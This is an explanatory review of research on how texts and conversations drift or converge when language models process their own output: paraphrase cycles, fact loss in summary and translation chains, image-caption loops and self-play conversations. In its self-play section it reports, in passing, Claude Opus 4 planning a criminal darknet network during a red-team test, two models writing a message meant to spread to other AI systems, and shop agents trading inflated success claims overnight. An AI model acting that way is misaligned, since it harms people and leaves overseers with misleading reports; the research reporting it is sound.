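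The summarising and the demand for abstraction probably kept the text from returning to its earlier wording. The negation itself may not be responsible, because plain negation is easy to reverse: "the door is open" becomes "the door is closed", and then "the door is open" again. For negation alone, Wang and colleagues' explanation would predict a two-step cycle.

The evidence for the stable region is stronger than the evidence for steady contraction. With a dispersion limit of 0.3, the whole paraphrase chain formed a single group. When Tacheny lowered the limit to 0.1, the chain split into five groups, and the last two were more spread out than the first three. Tacheny ran only one chain for each instruction, so the experiment can't show whether other sentences about music would have ended up in the same region.

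*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* provides a little evidence about repeated runs. Its experiments include a loop that repeatedly replaces a text with a paraphrase of it. Across the experiments, the spread between runs from the same starting text levelled off or grew only mildly, whereas in a chaotic loop small random differences between runs would grow exponentially. This is a rough check, with three runs per starting text, but it is consistent with wording that varies within limits.

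### Attempts to break the cycle

Wang and colleagues tried several ways to stop the alternation, mostly with GPT-4o-mini and the paragraphs. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 made successive versions differ more, but the two-step pattern was still visible, and above 1.5 the model produced nonsense. They normally passed on the most probable of ten candidates, which may have cancelled some of the added randomness. Temperature is also an unreliable remedy in conversations between models. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports no simple relationship between temperature and variety of meaning at temperatures from 0 to 2, and some of the text at 2 was fragmented.

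Varying the prompt did not remove the cycle either. At each step the researchers picked one of four instructions at random, but the four ("paraphrase", "rephrase", "rewrite" and "polish") mean almost the same thing. Geng and colleagues found that alternating prompts produced more distinct sentences than a single prompt, although some sentences still recurred.

The cycle persisted even when Wang and colleagues alternated among GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest that the models share a preference for certain wordings. Geng and colleagues alternated GPT-4o-mini with the much newer DeepSeek V4 Flash and again found repeated sentences among the new ones.

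Other changes measurably weakened the cycle. In one test, the researchers used a longer prompt to request varied vocabulary and sentence structure. In three others, they edited 5% of the text after every step.

| Change | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for variety | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Insert or delete words at random | 0.77 | 0.66 |
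| Swap words | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The synonym test is some of the best evidence that these cycles attract nearby texts. The researchers changed the text slightly at every step, and it mostly returned to its usual wording. Swapping words had a greater effect, perhaps because it damages the sentence structure, which the model then has to rebuild. Even then, the score was about twice the 0.32 that would correspond to a direct paraphrase.

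Showing the model its previous text as well as the current one produced a longer cycle. If the new version has to differ from both, a chain that has just produced A and B must produce C next. The model then sees only B and C, so A is allowed again and the chain repeats every three steps. A longer history would presumably lengthen the cycle further, until the model ran out of wordings it readily produces.

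Wang and colleagues recommend choosing at random from several candidate paraphrases. They compared this with always taking the candidate with the lowest or the highest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. Taking the highest reduced the cycling but also moved the text away from its original meaning. Random choice reduced the cycling with much less loss of meaning.

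The recommended method, picking at random from sampled candidates, is close to ordinary sampling, in which the model writes one paraphrase and the chain continues from it. The main experiment instead selected the most probable of ten candidates at every step, which pushes a chain toward greedy decoding. In everyday use, where nobody makes that selection, a chain would therefore probably cycle less regularly than the high scores suggest.

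More varied paraphrases may also be useful in practice. Wang and colleagues used five steps of paraphrase to create extra training data for a program that sorts news articles by topic. Accuracy was 83.1% without the extra data, 83.8% with the lowest-perplexity paraphrases and 84.4% with the highest-perplexity ones. The differences are small, and the highest-perplexity strategy preserves meaning least well.

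### Does the wording cycle or keep changing?

The two main studies appear to conflict most clearly on GPT-4o-mini, which both tested. Wang and colleagues found a periodicity score of 0.83 on English sentences, which suggests a strong cycle, but Geng and colleagues got 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 sampled steps. Part of the difference comes from decoding, since Wang and colleagues favoured the most probable paraphrase and Geng and colleagues let the model sample.

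The rest may come largely from the definition of repetition. A score of 0.83 means texts two steps apart have an average edit distance of 0.17. In a 120-character sentence, that is about 20 characters, or a few changed words. Geng and colleagues count a sentence as a repeat only if every character matches, so a chain can alternate between two recognisable forms and still, by their definition, produce a new sentence at every step.

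When a model repeatedly paraphrases a short sentence under greedy decoding, the wording usually settles into an exact cycle. With sampling, it tends to return to similar wording instead. Longer texts rarely repeat exactly, even if most of their parts recur. Repeated paraphrase therefore does not always lead to exact repetition, but wording that keeps changing is only weak evidence that a model is exploring new ways to express something.

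The program-rewriting chains of Gurkan and colleagues show the effect of the definition especially clearly, because they counted exact programs and program structures separately. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for "a small mutation", 300 steps produced an average of 52 different programs but only 1.7 different structures. When they asked for "exploratory modifications", the same model produced 269 programs and 140 structures. Results varied just as much between models. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, produced as few as 6 different programs in a chain, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 301, with no program repeated. That chain still had only 225 structures, so about a quarter of its programs reused an earlier structure.

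## Which facts and details survive?

When a text passes through many models, its main subject usually survives longer than its quotations, qualifications and supporting figures. How much detail survives depends on the model, the number of steps and especially the instruction.

Facts can change in a chain through at least three processes. In selective retention, a model drops some kinds of detail more readily than others. In cumulative error, mistakes build up because each participant sees only the latest version and can't check it against the original. In convergence on generic content, texts about different subjects become more alike.

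Each of these processes lowers a text's accuracy, so a falling accuracy score alone doesn't show that there is an attractor. Suppose that at each step, a model has a 3% chance of replacing each fact with a random false one. After 100 steps, about 5% of the original facts remain (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). All the chains end with similarly low scores, but their final texts contain different errors, so they haven't converged.

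### What summaries keep

*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) was apparently the first study of selective retention in language-model chains. The researchers gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT stories that psychologists had already used with human participants. The model summarised a story, then summarised its own summary, then summarised the result. The prompt told it to shorten the story and allowed it to omit information. The researchers preregistered their predictions and ran five chains in each of five experiments.

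ChatGPT tended to keep the same kinds of content as people had. Each coefficient below estimates a difference in the share of details retained, so 0.117 means about 12 percentage points.

| Content that survived better | Compared with | Example | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with gender stereotypes | Inconsistent with them | A wife cooks for a dinner party | 0.058 |
| Negative | Positive | An air passenger sits near a man with a nasty cold | 0.117 |
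| Social | Non-social | A student has an affair with a professor | 0.321 |
| Threat-related | Negative or neutral | A running shoe can cause sprained ankles | 0.523 |

The fifth experiment used invented creation myths and found an advantage of 0.076 for a mixture of negative, social and biologically strange details.

The threat result came from a different set-up, with five steps instead of three. ChatGPT received a consumer report and a list of statements meant to help a friend who was thinking of buying the product. A sensible adviser would also put the sprained ankles first, so the large coefficient may partly reflect the task rather than a general preference for threats.

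The model also changed some details instead of dropping them. In the story about the flight, the passenger sees a man "taking" an old woman's bag, which could mean that he is helping her or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly resolved such details negatively (coefficient 0.183). Once a summary describes a theft, the original ambiguity can't be recovered from it in the next step. This tendency toward negative events is compatible with the fall in toxicity that Perez and colleagues measured, because a polite summary can still report a theft.

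Most of the change happened in the first step. The story then stayed broadly the same for two more steps, even though the prompt asked for a shorter version each time. As the researchers point out, a single summary was therefore enough to produce the biases. The later steps added evidence that summaries mostly keep what the first one selected. They did not show that the biases grow, and the coefficients can't show this either, because they average over the steps. Most of the experiments also didn't test whether several different starting stories ended up alike.

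Much longer chains on a newer model also lost details early and then stabilized. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news article about a city renovating three libraries and tracked 26 details in it. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps on Gemini 3.0 Flash, with their usual instruction to share the important parts. On average, 8.8 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words.

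The city's name survived in every chain, and the city council was still mentioned in half of them. Dates survived 35% of the time, and the council's 6–3 vote survived 30% of the time. Quotations, hedges and most percentages had half-lives of one to three steps. People who read a final version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for people who read the original. Almost none of the people who read a final version could identify the councilman who had opposed the project.

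Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the nine or so surviving details as an attractor, but the experiment doesn't establish this. If nine details in an article are durable and 17 are fragile, the count will fall to nine and level off without anything drawing it there. An article with 20 durable details might level off at 20. To test for an attractor, the researchers would have to start from articles with very different numbers of details, as they did with degrees of certainty.

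They also tested whether emotions survived, using posts about leaving a job. After 100 steps, an AI judge still classified 94% of the angry posts as angry and 96% of the anxious ones as anxious, although both had become less negative. Only 4% of the disgusted posts still expressed disgust, and most of the others had become hopeful or anxious. The researchers then asked the model to share the final text with a human reader instead of another AI agent. After that one step, the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%.

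### Errors that build up in translation

A chain of translations shows cumulative error more clearly than a chain of summaries, because a translation is supposed to keep everything that a summary may leave out. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back, 100 times in a row. They used 150 documents each from datasets of book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both small and now old.

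A separate model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored factual accuracy by breaking each new English version into claims and checking them against the original. The score is the share of claims that the original supports, so it falls when a model invents or alters something, but omitting a fact doesn't by itself lower it.

One of the news stories was about a lorry driver. Llama translated it into Thai and back, and the facts changed as follows:

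| Round | Story |
|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver gets a fine because his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000 |
| 2 | A single stone slab falls off the lorry and damages a car worth up to £50,000 |
| 10 | A bus gets a $50,000 fine after a large rock comes off it and forces cars off the road |
| 50 | A bus gets $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion |
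| 100 | A small car gets $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock, again with an explosion |

By round 50, the vehicle that caused the accident had become the victim. Many individual changes were small, such as from a slab to a rock or from a fine to a payment. The figure 50,000 survived all 100 rounds, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. A test that checked only for the original numbers would count this detail as preserved.

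The choice of language made a large difference. For the news articles, the average change in the accuracy score from round to round was:

| Models | Through French | Through Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.004 | −0.018 |
| Mistral | −0.007 | −0.038 |
| Llama and Mistral, chosen at random for each translation | −0.007 | −0.035 |

These averages are useful for comparing conditions but not for projecting the total loss over a whole chain. A loss of 0.038 in each of 100 rounds would add up to 3.8, but the score can't fall by more than 1. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that Thai does worse because the models saw less of it in training.

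Mixing models did not reliably help. With Thai, the pair did slightly better than Mistral alone and much worse than Llama alone. With French, the researchers found that the pair produced slightly more distortion than either model alone, although its rate matches Mistral's to three decimal places.

Longer routes were less accurate. When each round went through both French and Thai, the accuracy score was 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. Adding Chinese and German lowered the ten-round score to 0.054, and the final score was again 0.04. Adding a third model, Gemma-2-9B, to the French and Thai route raised the ten-round score to 0.075, but the final score was still 0.04. A simpler explanation than an attractor for the identical final scores is that the chains had almost no accuracy left to lose.

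Lower temperature reduced the damage. In a test with Llama, French and 30 news articles, accuracy at a temperature close to zero dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. At a temperature of 1, it was still falling after 100 rounds. One article reported that UEFA, European football's governing body, had fined the English and Irish associations after crowds booed their national anthems. At the lowest temperature, the text still included the fines and the booing. At 0.75, the anthems themselves had been "deemed offensive", and at 1 the text referred only to unspecified "incidents".

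Stricter prompts also improved accuracy. The researchers compared a bare request to translate with two more restrictive prompts, the stricter of which told the model not to add, omit or modify any details. The stable low-temperature chains probably reached something close to a fixed point near the original text, like the French version of the prologue sentence. Staying near the original keeps a text accurate, but it isn't evidence that different articles converge.

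### From varied scenes to a few motifs

Convergence on generic content is easiest to see in loops that alternate between text and images. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes images. The generator drew a scene from a short text, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the generator drew a new picture from that description.

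The researchers chose 100 starting texts that were as different from one another as possible. They ran each at seven temperatures, which gave 700 chains of 100 steps each. One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents while trying to win support for a fragile peace deal. Its pictures moved from a politician to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and finally to a luxurious room decorated in red.

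By the end, the 700 chains fell into 12 groups of similar scenes, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. The researchers call the result "visual elevator music". Consecutive descriptions changed less after about 20 steps, and different starting texts led to similar scenes. This similarity is much better evidence of attraction than a low accuracy score, because it comes from comparing the ends of different chains.

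The number 12 is less certain. It comes from k-means clustering, a method that divides data into as many groups as the user requests. The researchers chose 12 by checking where adding groups stopped improving the fit much. They got between 14 and 20 groups when they analysed each temperature separately. Some of the 12 are also broad, such as natural landscapes and animals in dramatic lighting. Because there are several end points, the starting text may still influence which one a chain reaches, even if the chain loses nearly all its original detail.

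The instruction probably contributed to the style, because it asked LLaVA to describe each image "in vivid, artistic terms", which favours details like dramatic light over details like administrative paperwork. An image also can't carry every fact in a sentence. A picture of a man at a desk doesn't show that he is worried about a peace deal, so the next description is unlikely to mention it. Text-only chains don't have to pass facts through an image, and their convergence may be weaker.

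Changing the models did not prevent convergence. Hintze and colleagues tried 16 combinations of four image generators and four describing models, with 40 starting texts for each, and the images again ended in clusters. The describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variance in how much the text changed from step to step, and the image generator for 0.2%. In a few longer runs, chains occasionally moved from one motif to another, so some apparent end points may be temporary.

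*Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found a similar loss of detail in an earlier loop. A picture of a young person with a red frisbee on a beach lost the person by the fifth generation and had become a "mystical and cosmic scene" by the nineteenth. In another loop, *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that consecutive descriptions typically had a similarity above 0.8. This shows that individual chains settle quickly, but not whether they settle in the same place.

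### Do stronger models lose less?

Tests indicate that stronger models lose much less when told to preserve everything. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, had models pass on work briefs containing 12 facts, such as deadlines and the names of people responsible. At each of six steps, the model had to reissue the complete brief. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept at least 97% of the facts in every message format, while a Qwen2.5 model with only 1.5 billion weights kept between 61% and 82%.

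DeepSeek lost little, mostly when it first converted the brief into the required format. For the small Qwen model, the format affected losses both in that first conversion and in the later steps. It lost about a fifth of the facts when it converted the brief to JSON, a format with labelled fields, but only five more percentage points over the next five steps. When it wrote free prose, it lost 22 points over those same steps.

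Zeng also tested what happens to an existing error by using a program to replace one person's name with a false one after the third step of the Qwen chains. Three steps later, the false name remained in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, which is about as often as the true name survived when it was left unchanged. A model could not have worked out the true name, because nothing else in the brief revealed it. Faithful copying therefore preserves existing errors even as it stops new ones from accumulating.

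At least 97% of the facts in the brief survived, compared with 34% of those in the library article, although both experiments used recent models. The library chains were much longer, but most of their losses came early. The main reason for the difference is probably that the library instruction asked only for the important parts, while the other asked for the complete brief.

Models also differ in how much they compress. In several of the main tests in *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), GPT-4.1 lost more facts over multiple rounds of group discussion than Gemini-3 and Qwen-3.5 did. When asked to describe news articles briefly, it wrote 87 words on average, compared with 146 for Gemini-3 and 133 for Qwen-3.5. The researchers suggest that this brevity may explain part of the loss. Length limits can also remove facts regardless of their importance. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), GPT-6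 Luna's notes exceeded their word limit and lost a line that had gradually moved to the end.

Longer and harder documents still caused trouble for strong models in the spring of 2026. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, using edits that a second instruction should exactly reverse. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them back in date order. A program compared the result with the original on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores after one such round trip (two edits) and after ten (20 edits) included:

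| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |

OpenAI released the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 16 months apart, so the improvement was fast. The results also confirm that a short test can mislead, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

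The losses slowed. If every round trip had lowered GPT-5.4's score by the same proportion as the first, its score after ten would have been about 56 instead of 71.5. Approaching an attractor could produce this slowdown, but so would averaging over robust and fragile documents. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score did not level off and fell below 60.

Most of the damage came from occasional large errors rather than many small ones. For GPT-5.4, round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for 81% of the total loss, and 45% of its runs had no such round trip in 20 edits. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest ones mainly altered it. A wrong amount in a ledger is easier to overlook than a missing entry, which makes the ledger shorter.

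## What do models talk about when left to themselves?

Two copies of the same model, given no task, usually drift toward that model's typical subjects and style. Many of these conversations then get stuck repeating thanks, farewells or single symbols. The best-known case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Its conversations with itself tended to move from philosophy to gratitude, and then to spiritual language and near-silence. Conversations between Claude models from later in 2025 onward no longer ended that way, but most conversations in the latest published tests still ended in some kind of repetition.

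Researchers call a conversation between two copies of one model self-play, and a conversation between two different models mixed-play. In both, the sign of an attractor is that later replies become similar even when the openings differ.

### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which describes the company's tests of the model, analyses 200 conversations between two copies of it, each 30 turns long. The copies received only an open invitation, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, they soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked and praised each other at length. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages, and one printed example ends with little more than "[Silence]" and "[Perfect stillness]".

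The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 transcripts, an average of 96 times in each, or about three times per turn. "Dance" averaged 60 uses and "eternal" 54, and each appeared in at least 99% of transcripts. Some averages are misleading because the models kept repeating one symbol in a few transcripts. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per transcript, but one transcript contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total, and more than 80% had none.

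The card gives a figure near 100% only for the philosophical beginning of the conversations, and says that "most" reached spiritual themes. People sometimes overstate this. The forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, for example, says that about 100% of open-ended conversations progress into the state.

All 200 conversations began with much the same invitation, so they can't show that the state attracts conversations from many different starting points. Anthropic's automated safety tests are better evidence because they gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these conversations still reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and Claude Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and untraceable payments and ended with Buddhist phrases about a "gateless gate". Still,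 a task seems to keep most conversations from reaching the state for at least 50 turns.

The ending also depended on the copies having no way to stop. When they could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but typically hadn't reached the spiritual language, the emoji or the silence.

Anthropic did not intentionally train the model to do this, and had seen the same pattern in other Claude models. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman recalls that he and his colleague Kyle Fish had both seen similar transcripts online. Claude Opus 4 may have been trained on some of them, which could have strengthened the tendency, though nobody seems to have tested this.

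### Has the pattern weakened?

Anthropic repeated the experiment on several models for Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. Both the subjects and the endings had changed:

| Model | Most common subject | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual affirmations and symbols (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchange of single emoji (57%) |
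| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, mostly about its own experience (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |

Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The spiritual ending no longer appeared from the 4.5 generation onward, though finding no cases in 200 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

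The newer models were no better at keeping a conversation going. Claude Sonnet 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji 66% of the time, so its endings were in one sense more uniform than those of Opus 4.1. But "single emoji" is a loose category, because two conversations about quite different things count as the same if both end in a thumbs-up.

Mythos Preview stayed coherent for longer. In one example, two copies discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine, wrote a sonnet together, and then tried to say goodbye. One promised not to answer any more symbols, and the other thanked it for taking on that job, but the next message was a turtle symbol.

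These results may be out of date. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, published between June and September 2026, have no section on self-conversation.

### Two shopkeepers talking all night

Something similar has happened between agents doing real work. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The researchers added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and set sales targets. The researchers sometimes woke up to find that the two agents had chatted all night and moved on to "eternal transcendence".

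The printed messages mix this language with business. Cash announces an "ULTIMATE FINAL ACHIEVEMENT" after 12 hours and 47 minutes, with revenue up from $0 to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents. Claudius replies with an "ultimate final confirmation" and lists 27 notes chronicling the journey among the night's results. If those notes existed, a later session could have read them.

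Anthropic links these conversations to the spiritual state in Claude Opus 4. The vocabulary and mutual praise are clearly similar, but these agents were celebrating sales and apparently trying to finish. There is no count of how often this happened. Both agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4 at first and Sonnet 4.5 later, and Anthropic doesn't specify which one produced the transcript. More forceful prompting eventually solved the problem.

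### Other companies' models

In early 2026, researchers ran a similar test on models from many companies. They had two copies of each model talk to each other for 30 turns, with the standing instruction "You are a helpful assistant" and one of five open invitations, such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" Most models' conversations ended in a recognisable way that was roughly consistent across the five invitations.

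OpenAI's GPT-5.2 designed procedures. In one conversation, two copies drew up a "Growth Contract" for somebody's career and revised it to version 3.1, while asking each other for details of a job neither had. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, produced strings of invented cosmic words. Another model turned a big question into a governance framework and kept refining it, and another spent 30% to 50% of its turns saying goodbye. Claude Opus 4.5 got less stuck than most. Its copies said goodbye and exchanged several blank messages, until one remarked that the silence had become another loop.

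The researchers then tried to move GPT-5.2 away from its usual ending by asking it to talk about climbing. The two copies began with ordinary questions about styles and goals, then discussed why climbing gyms grade their routes differently and how best to explain this to a stranger. They stayed on the subject of climbing but narrowed to polishing one line, and by the end both were repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale" word for word.

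They also wrote a system prompt that forbade frameworks, numbered versions, code, decision trees and discussion of AI, and told the model to talk like a person. The conversation opened with why busy days can feel unsatisfying. By turn 22, GPT-5.2 was asking for two code words so it could choose a ten-minute task for a hypothetical person, and the final message was a set of rules for writing a first paragraph. The prompt had eliminated the headings and version numbers, but the model still produced procedures.

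Combining the prohibitions with the climbing topic worked better. In three runs, the conversation stayed on climbing and did not loop, though it became an extremely technical analysis of how a slipping foot leads to the next problem. A climber who read it thought the speakers seemed to know climbing only from books.

Asking one copy to play a human user did not reliably help. A conversation between two copies of Grok began with a bored office worker who wanted help with a spreadsheet and ended with both sides writing in capital letters about fantasy football, beer and a video-game boss. With Claude, the pretend user kept saying goodbye, with smaller and smaller gestures, until the laptop closed.

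Mixed-play conversations were odder than self-play ones but didn't always end differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote vows to honour it and composed a message meant to spread it to other AI systems. Claude then pointed out that they were repeating themselves, and Grok agreed. They ended by sending the same line of symbols back and forth. A few such conversations can't show how much each model influenced the other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studies this influence by comparing self-play and mixed-play debates.

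### How the endings change during training

The same researchers ran the test on OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, so the researchers could see when an ending appears.

After learning to predict text, OLMo goes through three more stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Early in this stage, the copies repeated lists of safety policies with ever longer chains of postscripts. Later, at step 6,000, all five conversations got stuck repeating whole paragraphs word for word, mostly polite offers of help.

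The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. After it, the conversations included programming tutorials and a fantasy story whose plot advanced. The last stage, reinforcement learning, rewards answers that pass an automatic check. Early checkpoints from this stage had the richest conversations, on subjects like physics, gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid. But by step 2,300, four of the five conversations had shrunk to phrases like "Just being. Together." and plant emoji.

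That calm, vaguely meditative ending looks a lot like Claude's, so it can't require Anthropic's training methods or Claude's particular character. But the released OLMo model had no clear attractor. Two of its five conversations were meditative, one was flattering, one stayed on a substantial subject and one turned to cultural themes.

### How far to trust these labels

With only five conversations per model, a different outcome in one would have changed the share with a given ending by 20 percentage points. The researchers also assigned the labels by reading transcripts, and they knew which model had written each one. Someone who expects GPT-5.2 to build systems may interpret a well-organised discussion of climbing as an example of it.

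A reader of the results offered a cruder measure of repetition that needs no labels. The reader compressed the transcript files, because repetitive text shrinks more. The file for Trinity Large, an Arcee AI model that often repeated itself exactly, shrank by a factor of 57, compared with about 11 for GPT-5.2. The large OLMo model's files shrank by a factor of 17 to 54 during supervised fine-tuning and by only 15 to 17 afterwards, which supports the claim that exact repetition became less common. But four files labelled with the same early checkpoint ranged from 17 to 54, so either chance or some difference in set-up affects the result a great deal. Files from mixed pairs shrank by a factor of only three to four, perhaps because the text was more varied or simply because those files held fewer conversations.

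Another reader noticed that the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 immediately wrote as if they were both AI systems, though the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" doesn't mention this. The researchers may have used a different system prompt for that model by mistake. The tone of invitations like "Go wherever feels right" may also have encouraged dreamy talk. The climbing test addresses this possibility only for GPT-5.2.

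The chat format may cause some endings. In one conversation, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 suddenly announced that it had been the human facilitator all along. Its message began with a marker that resembles the one opening a user's turn in Claude's training format. The model had just read a message that sounded final, and it may have been completing a transcript. The researchers saw this only once.

Bricknell (2026), in *mapping llm attractor states*, tried to find a model's attractors without letting it talk to itself. Bricknell gave DeepSeek V3 the 1,000 longest conversations from a public collection and asked at the end of each which part felt "most alive right now". The answers fell into five clusters. Four statistical methods gave that number, but they all used the same simplified version of the data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

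Bricknell could also predict the cluster from the conversation. The predictions had an average kappa of 0.505, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If the five clusters were equally common, that would mean about 60% correct, compared with 20% by guessing. This is useful for predicting the tone of a model's answer, but it is weak evidence for attractors. The model answered only once and its answer was not fed back to it, so the text had no chance to converge. The result also depended heavily on where the conversation began. For example, about a fifth of the conversations bordered on pornography, and one cluster was "sensual / embodied". A commenter suggested repeating the test with a blander question, because the request to feel deeply may have created some of the clusters.

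### Habit, preference or breakdown?

*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the spiritual ending to a small bias that repetition amplifies. It compares the conversations to games in which an AI system repeatedly redraws its own picture and often ends with a grotesque racial caricature. If a model has a slight tendency to be warm, one copy sends a warm message, and the other copy, which has the same tendency, makes the conversation warmer still.

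This fits most of the evidence. Mythos Preview also tends to end conversations with people early and hedges heavily about its own experience, so what it usually talks about in self-play, and how it ends, look like exaggerations of everyday habits. GPT-5.2's endless requests for details are what a helpful assistant normally sends to a user. The conversations that Claude Opus 4 was free to end had the gratitude without the mysticism, as expected if the tone built up gradually. But amplification doesn't explain why one habit wins over the others. Claude Opus 4, for example, was also inclined to write lists and offer help. A proper test would measure a new model's tendencies in single replies and use them to predict how its conversations end before running them.

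The endings might instead reflect what a model prefers, since no one else is directing the conversation. When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 its transcripts, the model described them as positive and joyous and concluded that such interactions should continue. In early testing with real users, conversations about consciousness were also one of the clusters in which the model expressed great happiness. But a model that tends to be enthusiastic will probably be enthusiastic about its own transcripts too, so its approval adds little independent evidence.

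Claude Opus 4's choices suggest that it does not prefer the blissful part of these conversations. When it could leave, it left long before that part. In a separate test with pairs of tasks, it preferred tasks that allowed free choice but showed no consistent preference for any topic. The looping farewells are especially hard to interpret as a preference, because both copies keep writing that they want to stop.

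Conversations with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also seem to end in more than one way. Readers who gave it plain invitations got bullet points about technology and business. One reader who started from an established mystical persona reported that it reliably ended in talk of stillness and sanctuary. If these endings revealed the model's own preferences, they should depend less on its persona.

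The researchers who tested OLMo suspected that a long conversation with no user is so unlike the training examples that the model loses its trained role as an assistant and falls back on the repetitive habits of a base model. The exact loops and the 2,725 spirals do look like such a breakdown. But much of OLMo's repeated text consisted of polite assistant phrases, which come from the later training that had supposedly worn off. Mythos Preview's endings were coherent, and Claude's characteristic ending changed from one generation to the next, so later training clearly affects how these conversations end.

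Talking to a copy of itself may be unfamiliar to a model because it gets nothing new to respond to, rather than because the other speaker is a copy. Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview with a user who sent nothing but "hi". For about seven turns, the model remarked on the repetition. It then spent 50 to 100 turns on increasingly elaborate stories, including one about 11 animals who confront a villain named "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji, or just "hi".

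## Do opinions and manners converge too?

In debates, each model tends to settle into its own way of talking, and partners partly adopt each other's manners. Opinions are less predictable. Groups of models often reach agreement, but what they agree on depends on accepted facts, the model's own leaning and the wording of the question, and some models hardly change position.

### Debates on set topics

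When models talk freely, they choose the subject as well as the style, so it is hard to separate the two. Ko and Geiping instead chose 20 disputed topics, including the death penalty, zoos, school uniforms and Pokémon GO, and had pairs of models debate each one for 20 turns. They told both models that they were in "a vibrant online discussion forum", and told one that it believed the case for the proposal and the other that it believed the case against. Each debate opened with a neutral remark.

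The researchers ran the debates in self-play and mixed-play. They added a self-play control in which neither copy had a side, and repeated some self-play debates with three random seeds. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, all well behind current ones. Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in 10-turn self-play debates because of the cost.

To compare the replies, the researchers turned each one into an embedding of 384 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 384 dimensions. Two replies about zoos will be close together in this space simply because both mention animals. The researchers therefore subtracted the average for the topic:

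position = embedding of the reply − average embedding of all replies on that topic

The result reflects how a reply differs from a typical reply on its subject. On average, the debates started in the same region and then diverged according to which model was debating. This also happened when neither copy was assigned a side, and repeated debates ended in similar regions, so the pattern doesn't depend on the assigned sides or on one unusual run.

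Ko and Geiping measured how distinct the regions were with a separation score. It uses the last reply of each debate, called the endpoint:

separation of A = (average squared distance between A's endpoints and the nearest other model's) / (average squared distance between A's endpoints and their own centre)

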